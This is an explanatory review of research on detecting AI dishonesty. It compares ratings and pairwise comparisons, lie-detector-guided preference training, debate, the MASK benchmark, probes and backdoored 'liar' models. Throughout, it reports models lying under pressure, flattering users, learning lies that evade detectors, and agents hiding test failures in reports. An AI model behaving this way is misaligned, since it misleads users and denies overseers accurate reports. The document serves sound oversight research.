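A well-known failure involved absolute feedback. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

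In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model.

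A thumbs-up is an absolute rating, because the user judges a single response. It doesn't measure whether the response is honest, and users may be especially unlikely to object to praise they haven't earned. The episode shows that absolute feedback can reward flattery, but not that it does so more than comparisons do, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a version of the same update trained on paired preferences.

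Developers can train directly on such unpaired labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each example is one response marked as desirable or undesirable. Training makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely, relative to the original model. If a rater correctly marks both "All tests passed" and "All tests passed, and I checked each one by hand" as undesirable, both become less likely. A paired comparison would have marked one of them as preferred. KTO loses this advantage if the rater believes the reports and marks both as desirable.

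Another approach is to have an AI judge score each response against a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

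The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each rubric, and on an opposite rubric that discouraged the same value. On average, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The effect was small, and it went in both directions when the researchers chose values at random. Still, it shows that a rubric can reward inappropriate agreement without any comparison. The experiment included no models trained on paired preferences, so it can't show which kind of training does less harm.

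Rubric scores can also turn back into comparisons during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO, a method in which the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt and the judge scores them all. GRPO doesn't use the scores directly. It calculates each response's advantage,

(score − group average)/(group standard deviation),

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose four dishonest reports get honesty scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 out of 7. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the report that scored 3 has an advantage of about +1.4. Training reinforces it even though the judge gave it a low score. An absolute rating can identify all four reports as dishonest, but this step discards that information unless an honest report is in the group or the developer handles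 all-dishonest groups differently.

### Using a lie detector to decide who judges

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, combined the two formats in a method called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). It gives each response an absolute lie flag before a comparison decides which response wins:

1. Developers train a lie detector on a small set of responses already labeled truthful or deceptive. The detector reads the model's internal activity rather than its text.
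2. The detector flags every response whose suspicion score exceeds a threshold.
3. A reliable but expensive labeler scores flagged responses, while a cheap labeler who tends to prefer lies scores the rest.
4. The two scores determine how likely each response is to win the comparison, and the winners and losers become training data.

The experiments used about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one prompt, an app's instructions include an internal log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that anything happened. Since the facts are in the prompt, a model that gives the deceptive response contradicts information it has, which comes close to dishonesty.

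Cundy and Gleave simulated both labelers rather than using people, with fixed scores of 1 for a truthful response, 2 for a lie the detector missed and −1 for a lie it caught. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these labelers choose a missed lie over a truthful response 73% of the time and a caught lie over a truthful response 12% of the time. Cundy and Gleave give 5% for the second figure, but their scores imply 12%, and a follow-up study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), also gives 12%.

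If the detector catches a share t of the lies, a lie wins 73% − 61% × t of the comparisons. The truth therefore wins most comparisons once the detector catches more than about 38% of lies. Catching 38% was far from enough to make some models honest. The table compares the calculated share of comparisons that lies won with how often three trained models lied.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Comparisons won by lies | Trained model's responses that were lies |
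|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and makes the preferred responses in existing pairs more likely than the rejected ones. With realistic detectors, models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time. Under GRPO, the policy writes new responses and learns from their scores, so it can find the kinds of lie that the detector misses. Those lies score one point more than the truth. With β = 0.1, the default in these experiments, a reward model that identified them perfectly would multiply their odds by e^10, or about 22,000. The actual reward models were less precise, and Cundy and Gleave found that a more powerful one generally led to more lying.

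A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model also reduced lying. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the rate of lying fell toward zero as the penalty increased. When the penalty was weak, about 90% of responses were lies that the detector missed, and many followed the same odd template.

Many of the lies that went undetected still had higher suspicion scores than truthful responses, but fell just below the threshold used in training. A lower threshold could have caught them, but with more false alarms.

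### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested SOLiD on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), using a method similar to GRPO. When the detector caught 99% of lies in the training data, the share of the trained model's responses that were undetected lies was 34% for the smallest model and 14% for the largest. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend. The improvement with size was clearest when the detectors caught most lies.

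With weaker detectors, larger models did make the problem worse, perhaps because their reward models were better at learning which lies escape detection. But the larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the penalty kept them close to that starting point. Even so, 14% is about one response in seven, and it excludes lies that the detector caught.

SOLiD worked less well when the detector's training data differed from the responses it had to check. Detectors trained on examples from the MASK benchmark kept undetected lies almost as low as detectors trained on matching data, especially in larger models, but they raised many more false alarms. With Qwen models, a threshold that caught 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful responses. If 50 of 1,000 responses were lies, the detector would flag 45 lies and more than 285 truthful responses, and the expensive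 labeler would have to review them all.

A similar mismatch arose when a detector trained on text from other models was used to check the policy's own writing. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, thresholds that caught nearly all lies also flagged more than half of the truthful responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that a detector needs training on the same kind of text it will check.

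The researchers also tested SOLiD-Defer, which gives every flagged response a score of −1 instead of sending it to the expensive labeler, so a false alarm directly penalizes an honest response. When the detectors caught at least 90% of lies, this version left about as many undetected lies as the original, roughly 10% to 20% of responses. It still worked with a mismatched detector that flagged up to half of the truthful responses.

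The assumed scores help explain why. If a detector catches 99% of lies and wrongly flags 50% of truthful responses, and flags within a pair are independent, a lie wins only about 31% of comparisons. The truthful response still has the advantage because the detector flags it less often.

Real preference data would be harder to handle. Every pair in these experiments contained one truthful and one deceptive response, but when lies are rare, most random pairs contain two truthful ones. The simulated labelers also gave all truthful responses the same score, however useful they were, so the experiments couldn't measure how much usefulness a developer might give up for honesty.

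If both responses were lies and the detector caught only one, the same scores would give the missed lie a 95% chance of winning. A developer could avoid rewarding it by first checking whether either response was honest enough to win, but that check couldn't rely on the detector, which had already missed the lie.

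## What should a suspect response be compared with?

A suspect response is usually best compared with another answer from the same model to the same question, given without an incentive to lie. Another model's answer, a reference answer or an opposing argument can show that a response is wrong or incomplete, but not whether it is dishonest. The choice of alternative can matter as much as the choice between absolute rating and paired comparison, because an evaluator learns nothing from comparing two responses that share a falsehood or are identical.

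### Another model's answer

A developer who doubts an agent's report that "All tests passed" can ask a second agent to run the same tests on the same code. The second report may reveal failures that the first left out. If the second agent instead redoes the whole job, any failures it reports may come from its own bugs, so the first report may still be true.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence. Models often make the same mistakes. In the test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong option. They may also face the same pressure to lie. Ren and colleagues found in early 2025 that GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of their test cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. If the two lied independently, both would lie in about 12% of cases. The real overlap is probably larger, because each test prompt pushes every model toward the same false claim. When both lie,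 an evaluator would see two answers that agree and have little reason to suspect either.

### A trusted reference answer

A reference answer comes from a source the evaluator trusts, such as an expert's solution or a test log. If an evaluator asks a model which country Bishkek is in, for example, the reference answer is Kyrgyzstan. A reference answer can expose a falsehood that two models share, but it shows only whether a claim is true.

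| What the model believes | What it says | Matches the reference? | What the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyzstan | Kyrgyzstan | Yes | Honest and right |
| Kyrgyzstan | Germany | No | A lie |
| Germany | Germany | No | An honest mistake |
| Germany | Kyrgyzstan | Yes | A lie that happens to be true |

The reference cannot separate the lie "Germany" from the honest mistake "Germany", and it passes the lie that happens to be true.

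Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used in training had a correlation of .87 with the accuracy of a model's beliefs but −.60 with its honesty. Someone who checked responses only against reference answers could have mistaken accuracy for honesty and concluded that larger models were more honest. Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, though, because the test doesn't count a statement as a lie when the model has no consistent belief, and smaller models contradicted themselves more often in neutral questioning.

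### An opponent's argument

An evaluator without a reference can ask other AI systems to argue for each answer. In a debate, two AI advisers defend opposing answers and a judge picks one, which resembles a forced choice. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a consultancy, a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it, which resembles an absolute rating. Researchers usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

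*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both on questions about science fiction stories. The advisers could read the story, but the judges could see only what the advisers wrote. A program marked which of the advisers' quotes appeared in the story. Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Judges | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
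|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The experiment measured whether judges found the right answer, not whether they detected dishonesty, but the two are fairly close here. An adviser defending the wrong answer had access to the story that contradicted it. The models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, so to get convincing lies, Khan and colleagues chose wrong answers that were plausible enough to argue for.

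Every transcript had the same 900-word limit, with consultants allowed 300 words per argument and debaters 150, so debate did not win by giving judges more to read. The formats differed in whose evidence the judge saw. When human judges made mistakes in consultancies, it was most often because they had failed to get the key quotes from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same problem in an earlier experiment, where consultants caused many errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. It also notes that the setup in which judges did worse than in debate was the usual one, where the consultant is wrong half the time.

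### How much comes from seeing both sides?

The best evidence on this comes from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), which used 433 questions of the same kind and added two setups that fall between consultancy and debate.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The argument for one answer | 68% |
| The arguments for both answers, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
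| The same two arguments side by side | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could reply to the other | 77% |

The judge still read each argument alone when accuracy rose from 68% to 72%, so that gain came from extra information. Accuracy then rose to 75% when the judge saw the same arguments together, so that gain came from the format. The last two percentage points could come from rebuttal, but Arnesen and colleagues doubt it because one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were just as accurate. They had also trained the debaters and the consultants separately, so the debaters may have made better arguments.

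The signal detection model predicts that a judge who is right 68% of the time about one argument will be right about 75% of the time with two, whether it sees them together or rates them separately. Side-by-side judging reached that figure, and separate judging fell three points short. The differences are small, but they suggest that an evaluator gains at least as much from having the other side's evidence as from seeing the two arguments side by side.

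AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment gained far more from debate, 22 points, and much of that probably came from removing their bias toward agreeing with the consultant. Arnesen and colleagues report that the AI judge in that study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that always agrees scores exactly 50% when half the consultants are wrong, however good the evidence is. Debate prevents this because the judge can't agree with both sides. Arnesen and colleagues had trained their own judge not to favor the consultant, and it gained only nine points in total from debate.

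Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. Clever arguments made it easier for the adviser defending the wrong answer to mislead the judge. An opponent who challenges "All tests passed" should therefore quote the log rather than argue about the agent's character.

More persuasive advisers helped judges in debates but not in consultancies. Khan and colleagues made their advisers more persuasive without training them, mainly by having each one draft several arguments and using a language model to pick the most convincing. Judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Arnesen and colleagues trained their advisers instead. Debate training raised judge accuracy by four points, while consultancy training had no clear effect. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words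 from the story, but 98% of the material the consultants quoted in their second speech came from their first.

### When an opponent helps less

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions with images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat a judge working alone when the advisers could read an article that the judge couldn't. But judges who could read the article themselves did better still, and on text questions without a hidden article, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles that the strongest judge got wrong and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw.

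Assigning the positions may also make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse. Kenton and colleagues therefore separately examined cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen. That answer was right 88% of the time on questions with a hidden article, 84% on other text questions and 71% on questions with images.

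Judges who heard only a consultant accepted its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made them much better at spotting wrong answers but slightly more likely to reject right ones. On the hidden-article questions, judges were more accurate overall with the consultant alone. This is the base-rate problem again, since a judge who always trusts an adviser that is right 88% of the time will score 88% and catch none of its errors. Overall accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for choosing between debate and consultancy if a company wants to find rare lies.

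Later experiments have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found no benefit from consultancy, after which accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Debate helped one AI judge, GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%. It seemed to hurt another, Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that drop could be due to chance.

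Some judges may do better if the advisers cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest judge but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. In an honesty review, cooperating advisers could also agree on a falsehood.

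A single persuasive argument is a poor guide to the truth when the listener doesn't know the subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims to people with little confidence in their own answers. The models were relatively less persuasive when arguing for falsehoods to people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence offered little protection overall, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

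### The model's own belief

None of these alternatives shows what the model under test believes. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark compares a model's statement with its own answers in a neutral setting. It works in four steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement, for example in a press release.
2. The researchers ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
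3. An AI judge reads each response and notes what it claims, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.
4. A program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the statement counts as a lie. An evasive answer does not.

MASK therefore compares two answers. Its AI judge extracts one claim at a time, and a program compares the claims. Ren and colleagues found that this worked better than asking the judge directly whether the statement and the belief matched, which was unreliable. In a check of 150 examples, the automatic verdicts agreed with verdicts based on human labels 86.4% of the time.

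The researchers also took GPT-4o out of its role after each answer and asked whether it had just lied. Its replies matched MASK's verdict in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive answers. This supports the idea that the statements were lies rather than mistakes, although a model willing to lie might also lie about having lied.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of pressure in its summary of the benchmark, including requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and to stand by a false answer the model has already given. In one of the six, the prompt supplies the private facts and encourages the model to tell the user something else, so no neutral question is needed.

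In early 2025, the ten models in the main comparison lied in 26.6% to 63.0% of cases. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the prompts and did not check for it in each response. They also avoided prompts that might change the model's mind, such as ones announcing new evidence, because a model that sincerely changes its belief isn't lying.

The method is harder to use on ordinary work. Checking one yes-or-no claim takes five extra questions, and a work report may contain dozens of claims. Also, a neutral question about a one-off event, such as a test run, is useful only if the event's output is still in the model's context.

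### When a model defends what it doesn't believe

Asad and colleagues tried a cheaper approach, asking the model to assess each answer as it gave it. The model reported its belief, meaning how likely the answer was to be true, and its commitment, meaning how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. Both used a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then calculated

gap = commitment − belief.

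If a model reports a commitment of 0.7 to an answer and a belief of 0.2 in it, the gap of 0.5 means the model would defend an answer it rates as probably false.

Three open-weight models were first told to give false answers to questions about ethical dilemmas. When Qwen3-32B had to make a false answer seem honest, its deceptive answers averaged 0.44 for commitment and 0.07 for belief. Telling it to express maximum certainty as well raised commitment to 0.85, while belief fell slightly to 0.05. The added instruction made the model more willing to defend the lie but no more likely to call it true.

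The gap also appeared when the models hadn't been asked to say anything false. Qwen and another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, answered questions from MASK and DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios with conflicting motives. For answers that the AI monitor flagged as deceptive, average commitment was 0.03 to 0.31 higher than average belief in all eight combinations of model, test and prompt. For unflagged answers, average belief was slightly higher than average commitment in every combination.

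Low belief was a better warning sign than the gap. Asad and colleagues rated answers as more suspicious the less the model believed them, then measured how well this separated flagged from unflagged answers. The AUC reached 0.89 for emergent deception, which arises without an instruction to say something false. For Qwen, belief gave AUCs of 0.88 on DeceptionBench and 0.86 on MASK, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for commitment. An evaluator should therefore ask a model how likely its answer is to be true rather than how well it could defend that answer.

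Including answers to prompts that required falsehoods raised the AUC to as high as 0.99. That figure is less impressive because it mixes answers to different prompts. A model told to give a wrong answer can report low belief in that answer just because it followed the instruction.

To check that low belief wasn't just an effect of the original prompt, the researchers showed each model its answer again in a fresh conversation without the original instructions. Qwen and GLM gave their emergent deceptive answers average belief scores between 0.16 and 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for unflagged answers. This absolute rating of the model's own work needs no second answer, but it relies on the model reporting its belief honestly, which a more strategically deceptive model might not do.

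The method failed on some models that had learned to give false answers. These models, from the Liars' Bench test set by Kretschmar and colleagues, answered questions correctly unless the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. For two of them, the triggered false answers had average belief scores of 0.84 and 0.87. For one of these models, AUC values for belief, commitment and a measure based on word probabilities were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

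Asad and colleagues suggest that these models behaved as if they believed the false answers, which would make the answers mistakes rather than lies. But they gave the right answer when the trigger was absent, so asking each question with and without the trigger would have exposed the contradiction. To do that, the evaluator would still have to think of removing the woman's name.

When readers compared two deceptive answers, they usually said they would follow the one with higher commitment, although they couldn't see the model's reports. Neither answer was honest, so training a model on their choices would have rewarded the lie it was more ready to defend. Commitment may not have caused the preference, because the answers also differed in other ways.

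Training can also widen the gap. The researchers trained Qwen to prefer unethical answers, without mentioning deception or confidence. On answers that the monitor flagged both before and after training, commitment rose by about 0.1 and belief hardly changed. They also showed the model a deceptive and an honest response of its own and asked which it would be more likely to write. On DeceptionBench, it chose the deceptive one 31% of the time before training and 73.5% afterward. But when it judged deceptive responses one at a time after training, it recognized at least 95% of them, so its new preference wasn't caused by a failure to recognize deception.

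### The same model with a different user

Paired prompts can reveal sycophancy that a single answer would not show. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) gives an example in which a geography professor says he believes Bishkek is in Germany and asks the model what it believes. A reviewer could ask again with the professor saying Kyrgyzstan instead, then compare the answers.

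If the model says "Kyrgyzstan" both times, the professor's opinion made no difference. If it says "Germany" both times, it is probably just mistaken. If it agrees with him both times, his opinion changed the answer. The reviewer can see this without knowing where Bishkek is, so the method is useful for political or moral questions that have no reference answer.

A single agreeable reply isn't enough to show sycophancy, because the user may be right. In Bajwa and Poesio's data, 29% of the candid replies agree with a professor whose claim is true. They included these replies because a detector that had learned only to spot agreement would flag them all. Each of their pairs keeps the user's claim the same and changes the reply, so the pairs test whether a detector can recognize sycophancy, not how much a user's opinion sways the model.

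A model can give different answers to the same prompt by chance, so a reviewer has to repeat the questions to measure how much a user's opinion influences the answer. If the model says "Germany" to 30 of 100 professors who believe this and to 2 of 100 who believe the opposite, the opinion shifted the frequency of that answer by 28 percentage points.

Such a shift isn't always dishonest. A professor's opinion is evidence about geography, and an unsure model could reasonably give it some weight. Asking a third version of the question, with no opinion in it, helps to distinguish dishonesty from reasonable deference. If the model consistently answers "Kyrgyzstan" to that version, and "Germany" only to people who want to hear it, the "Germany" answers look much more like lies.

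The same design can test the effect of incentives. In one run, a reviewer could tell a coding agent that failed tests will end the project, and in another, that the team needs a list of failures to fix. If both runs produce the same log but the agent hides the failures only in the first report, the incentive is the likely reason.

### Looking for the lie inside the model

Researchers can also compare what happens inside a model when it gives two answers. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, measured how complicated a model's internal activity was. The calculation splits the activity into independent patterns and finds the strength of each (its singular value, σ). The score, called residual rank, is the share of the total strength left over after removing the eight strongest patterns:

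1 − (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₈)/(sum of all σ).

A model that knows one answer and states another may have more going on inside it than a model that is simply wrong. To test this, Nyoma trained a small GPT-2 model to answer correctly except when it saw a trigger. Its average score was 0.076 for honest answers and 0.165 for triggered false ones. A second model, trained only on the false answers, scored 0.077 when it gave them, so the first model's higher score didn't come from the answers being wrong.

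Nyoma then used three ordinary chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. He chose facts that a model answered correctly when asked directly but lied about in a role-play. For each fact, he scored the model's internal activity in the two cases and picked the answer with the higher score as the lie. This identified the lie in every pair for all three models (18, 40 and 34 pairs). It also worked for lies the models made up themselves in a bluffing game, and when a prompt told them to make the lie sound natural.

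The score was less reliable without a matching answer. On the smallest chat model, it averaged 0.176 for honest answers, 0.208 for genuine mistakes in which the model made something up, and 0.227 for role-play lies. A threshold of 0.2 would separate the average lie from the average honest answer, but it would also flag the average mistake. A hard question seems to raise the score in the same way a lie does. When both answers are to the same question, its difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out, like the shared noise in the signal detection model. The scores for the three kinds of answer overlapped less on the 7-billion-parameter model and not at all on the third model, Phi-3-mini.

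The perfect record in pairs calls for some caution because every pair contained exactly one lie. The rule was never tested on pairs of honest answers, where it could have wrongly flagged one. The lies also came from longer prompts that told the model to play a role. Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length on the smallest chat model and still got 20 out of 20 pairs right, so length is an unlikely explanation for that model's result. But fiction and games may produce unusual activity for reasons other than dishonesty.

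The choice of alternative also matters when researchers train such detectors. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Each probe learned from pairs in which the model received the same true statement, once with an honest instruction and once with a dishonest one. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer of the model that the probe read and 2.5% for the set of facts.

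All the probes learned from pairs, but the contrast within the pairs varied. A probe trained on a generic honest and deceptive persona had an AUC of only 0.374 on MASK's questions about well-known facts, meaning it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than dishonest ones. Training with instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUC to 0.697. The researchers picked the best instructions after seeing the results, so a new test would probably show a smaller gain.

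Results on Liars' Bench suggest that some kinds of lie are much harder to detect than others. Natarajan and colleagues describe the benchmark as a large collection of honest and deceptive outputs in six scenarios. Their generic probe already had an AUC of 0.984 on the part in which prompts explicitly tell the model to lie. The trained-in false answers that Asad and colleagues took from the same benchmark were much harder to detect. Some of those models were also unreliable for testing, since only six of the twelve combinations of model and trigger behaved as intended. Both studies used absolute rating, scoring each response on its own, so neither shows whether pairing the benchmark's examples would help.

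### When the honest and dishonest answers are identical

In some cases, neither format can detect a lie from the words of a response alone. Bajwa and Poesio used a set of 27 scenarios called AI Liar. Each scenario has an honest and a deceptive version with exactly the same question and answer. Only the background information in the system prompt differs, and it determines whether the answer is honest or deceptive.

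An evaluator who sees only the question and answer will find both versions equally suspicious, apart from random noise, so sensitivity (d′) is zero. Yes-or-no verdicts and forced choices will both be right 50% of the time on average, however skilled the evaluators are and however many are asked.

An agent might report "All tests passed" both after a clean run and after a run whose failures it wants to hide. Comparing the two reports wouldn't help a developer tell which is false, because they are identical. The test logs would show which is false, and a neutral question about the results could show whether the agent had understood its log.

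The added context can also make a test too easy. Bajwa and Poesio trained their probes on pairs whose system prompts explicitly describe the assistant as honest or deceptive. A detector could have scored perfectly by looking for the word "deceptive", which a dishonest agent's real instructions are unlikely to contain, so they kept the probes from reading the system prompt.

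## How can an honesty review combine ratings and comparisons?

Reviewers can rate every response on its own, then compare only the flagged responses with an alternative. The ratings provide a threshold and an estimate of the base rate. The comparison can then remove false alarms if it gives evaluators evidence that the first rater didn't have. Research on exams and chatbots supports parts of this design, though it measured quality rather than dishonesty. Other parts are supported only by argument.

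### Answers other than "A" or "B"

If a comparison also offers the answers "both dishonest", "neither" and "cannot tell", evaluators don't have to label one of two honest responses dishonest or one of two dishonest responses honest. A single "tie" option would be less useful, because honest pairs, dishonest pairs and pairs the evaluator couldn't judge would all get the same answer.

Votes on chatbots show how hard draws are to interpret. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of votes, 30% to 40% of which were draws. Draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings, so a draw doesn't seem to mean that two models are equally good. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. An honesty evaluator might likewise declare a draw because the task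 was trivial.

Statistical models can include ties without settling what they mean. Davidson's model, from 1970, adds one number to Bradley–Terry, ν, which sets how common ties are. As *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) writes it, the chances of the three outcomes are proportional to

- e^s₁ for a win by the first response
- e^s₂ for a win by the second
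- ν × e^((s₁ + s₂)/2) for a tie.

With ν = 1 and honesty scores of 6 and 5, the first response wins 50.6% of comparisons, the second wins 18.6%, and 30.7% are ties. Adding a constant k to both scores multiplies all three terms by e^k, which leaves the chances unchanged, so this model has no fixed zero either. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes an older model by Rao and Kupper that has the same limitation, because evaluators declare a tie when two scores differ by less than a set amount, however high or low the scores are.

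Davidson's model may also fit badly. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), it fitted the data clearly worse than simple rules such as counting a tie as half a win for each side.

The options "both dishonest" and "neither" provide a zero point because the evaluator has to judge each response against a standard, but that standard can drift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between fixed versions of models. Voters could pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 it rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

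The rise also appeared among voters whom the researchers followed for at least a month, so a change in who voted doesn't explain it. Neither do measured changes in the prompts and the website. If honesty evaluators became stricter in the same way, an unchanged model would seem to become less honest.

Chen and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a design that combines a forced choice with a separate judgment of whether the answers are acceptable. In an honesty review, evaluators could say which response is less honest and then whether each one is dishonest.

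Research on human lie detection gives mixed evidence for offering a "cannot tell" option. Street and Richardson tested an "unsure" option, which reduced accusations without improving accuracy. In a later paper, *Descartes Versus Spinoza* (2015), they found that people showed a truth bias when they had to answer "true" or "false", but did not seem to believe statements automatically when they could express indecision. Reviewers should count "cannot tell" answers separately and look for more evidence on the outputs that received them, because treating those outputs as honest would hide the evaluators' doubts.

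### Anchors of known honesty

Anchors are responses whose honesty researchers have already established, for example from logs and neutral questions. Reviewers mix the anchors in with the responses under review and place every response on one comparison scale. If the honest anchors score above 1 and the dishonest ones below −1, a new response at −2 looks dishonest even if it beat most of the other new responses.

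Without anchors, researchers need another way to set the cut-off. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, had AI judges rank sentences from news articles by how biased their wording was, then labeled every sentence with an above-average score as biased. In the best version, 80.3% of the labels matched those of trained experts. But the published error rates imply that about half the sentences were biased, which made the average a good cut-off. If only 5% of work reports were dishonest, the same rule would still flag roughly half of all reports.

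Exam boards use an anchored form of comparative judgment to keep standards steady when the questions change. *A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement* (Benton, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes 13 trials and seven live uses by OCR, an English exam board. Examiners see one script from an earlier exam and one from the new exam, with the marks hidden, and choose the better one. The researchers then use the marks to find which scores on the two exams are equivalent, meaning that scripts with those scores are equally likely to be chosen.

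Benton (2025), in *Is one comparative judgement exercise for one exam paper sufficient*, gives an example from A level English literature. In June 2019, students needed 53 marks out of 60 for an A on one paper. Six examiners compared 466 pairs of scripts, and the equivalent score in autumn 2020 came out as 56, give or take 2.

In OCR's 13 trials, the actual grade boundaries were never more than two marks outside the range that the comparisons suggested. This makes the method plausible but doesn't prove it accurate, because the actual boundaries could be wrong too.

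Precision also depends on having scripts near the grade boundary. Benton reports that most equivalent scores were accurate to within 3 marks, but the score for grade E on another literature paper was 17, give or take 12, because few autumn scripts had low marks. Honesty anchors should therefore include borderline cases, such as misleading omissions, as well as blatant lies and fully candid reports.

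The exam board OCR's method combines the two formats. Each script keeps its ordinary mark, and the comparisons show what quality of work that mark represents. An honesty review could use this method to detect drift in raters' standards. If reports rated 3 this month win half their comparisons with reports rated 4 last month, the raters have probably become about a point stricter. This check would take too long to run on every batch, because a typical OCR exercise took about 30 hours of examiners' time.

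The Chatbot Arena votes give some evidence that fixed references can remove drift. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from other models' pairs, then subtracted it from the model's own results. Across 18 unchanged models, this adjustment reduced the average rise in these votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

### What evaluators should see first

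Evaluators can rate a response before they see the alternative, so that the alternative can't influence their first verdict. PRePair, which uses this order, mostly helped weaker AI judges. For human evaluators, the case for this order rests on argument alone, and people might defend their first verdict after seeing evidence against it. If reviewers record the verdicts before and after the comparison, they can see how often the alternative changed a verdict and whether the change was an improvement.

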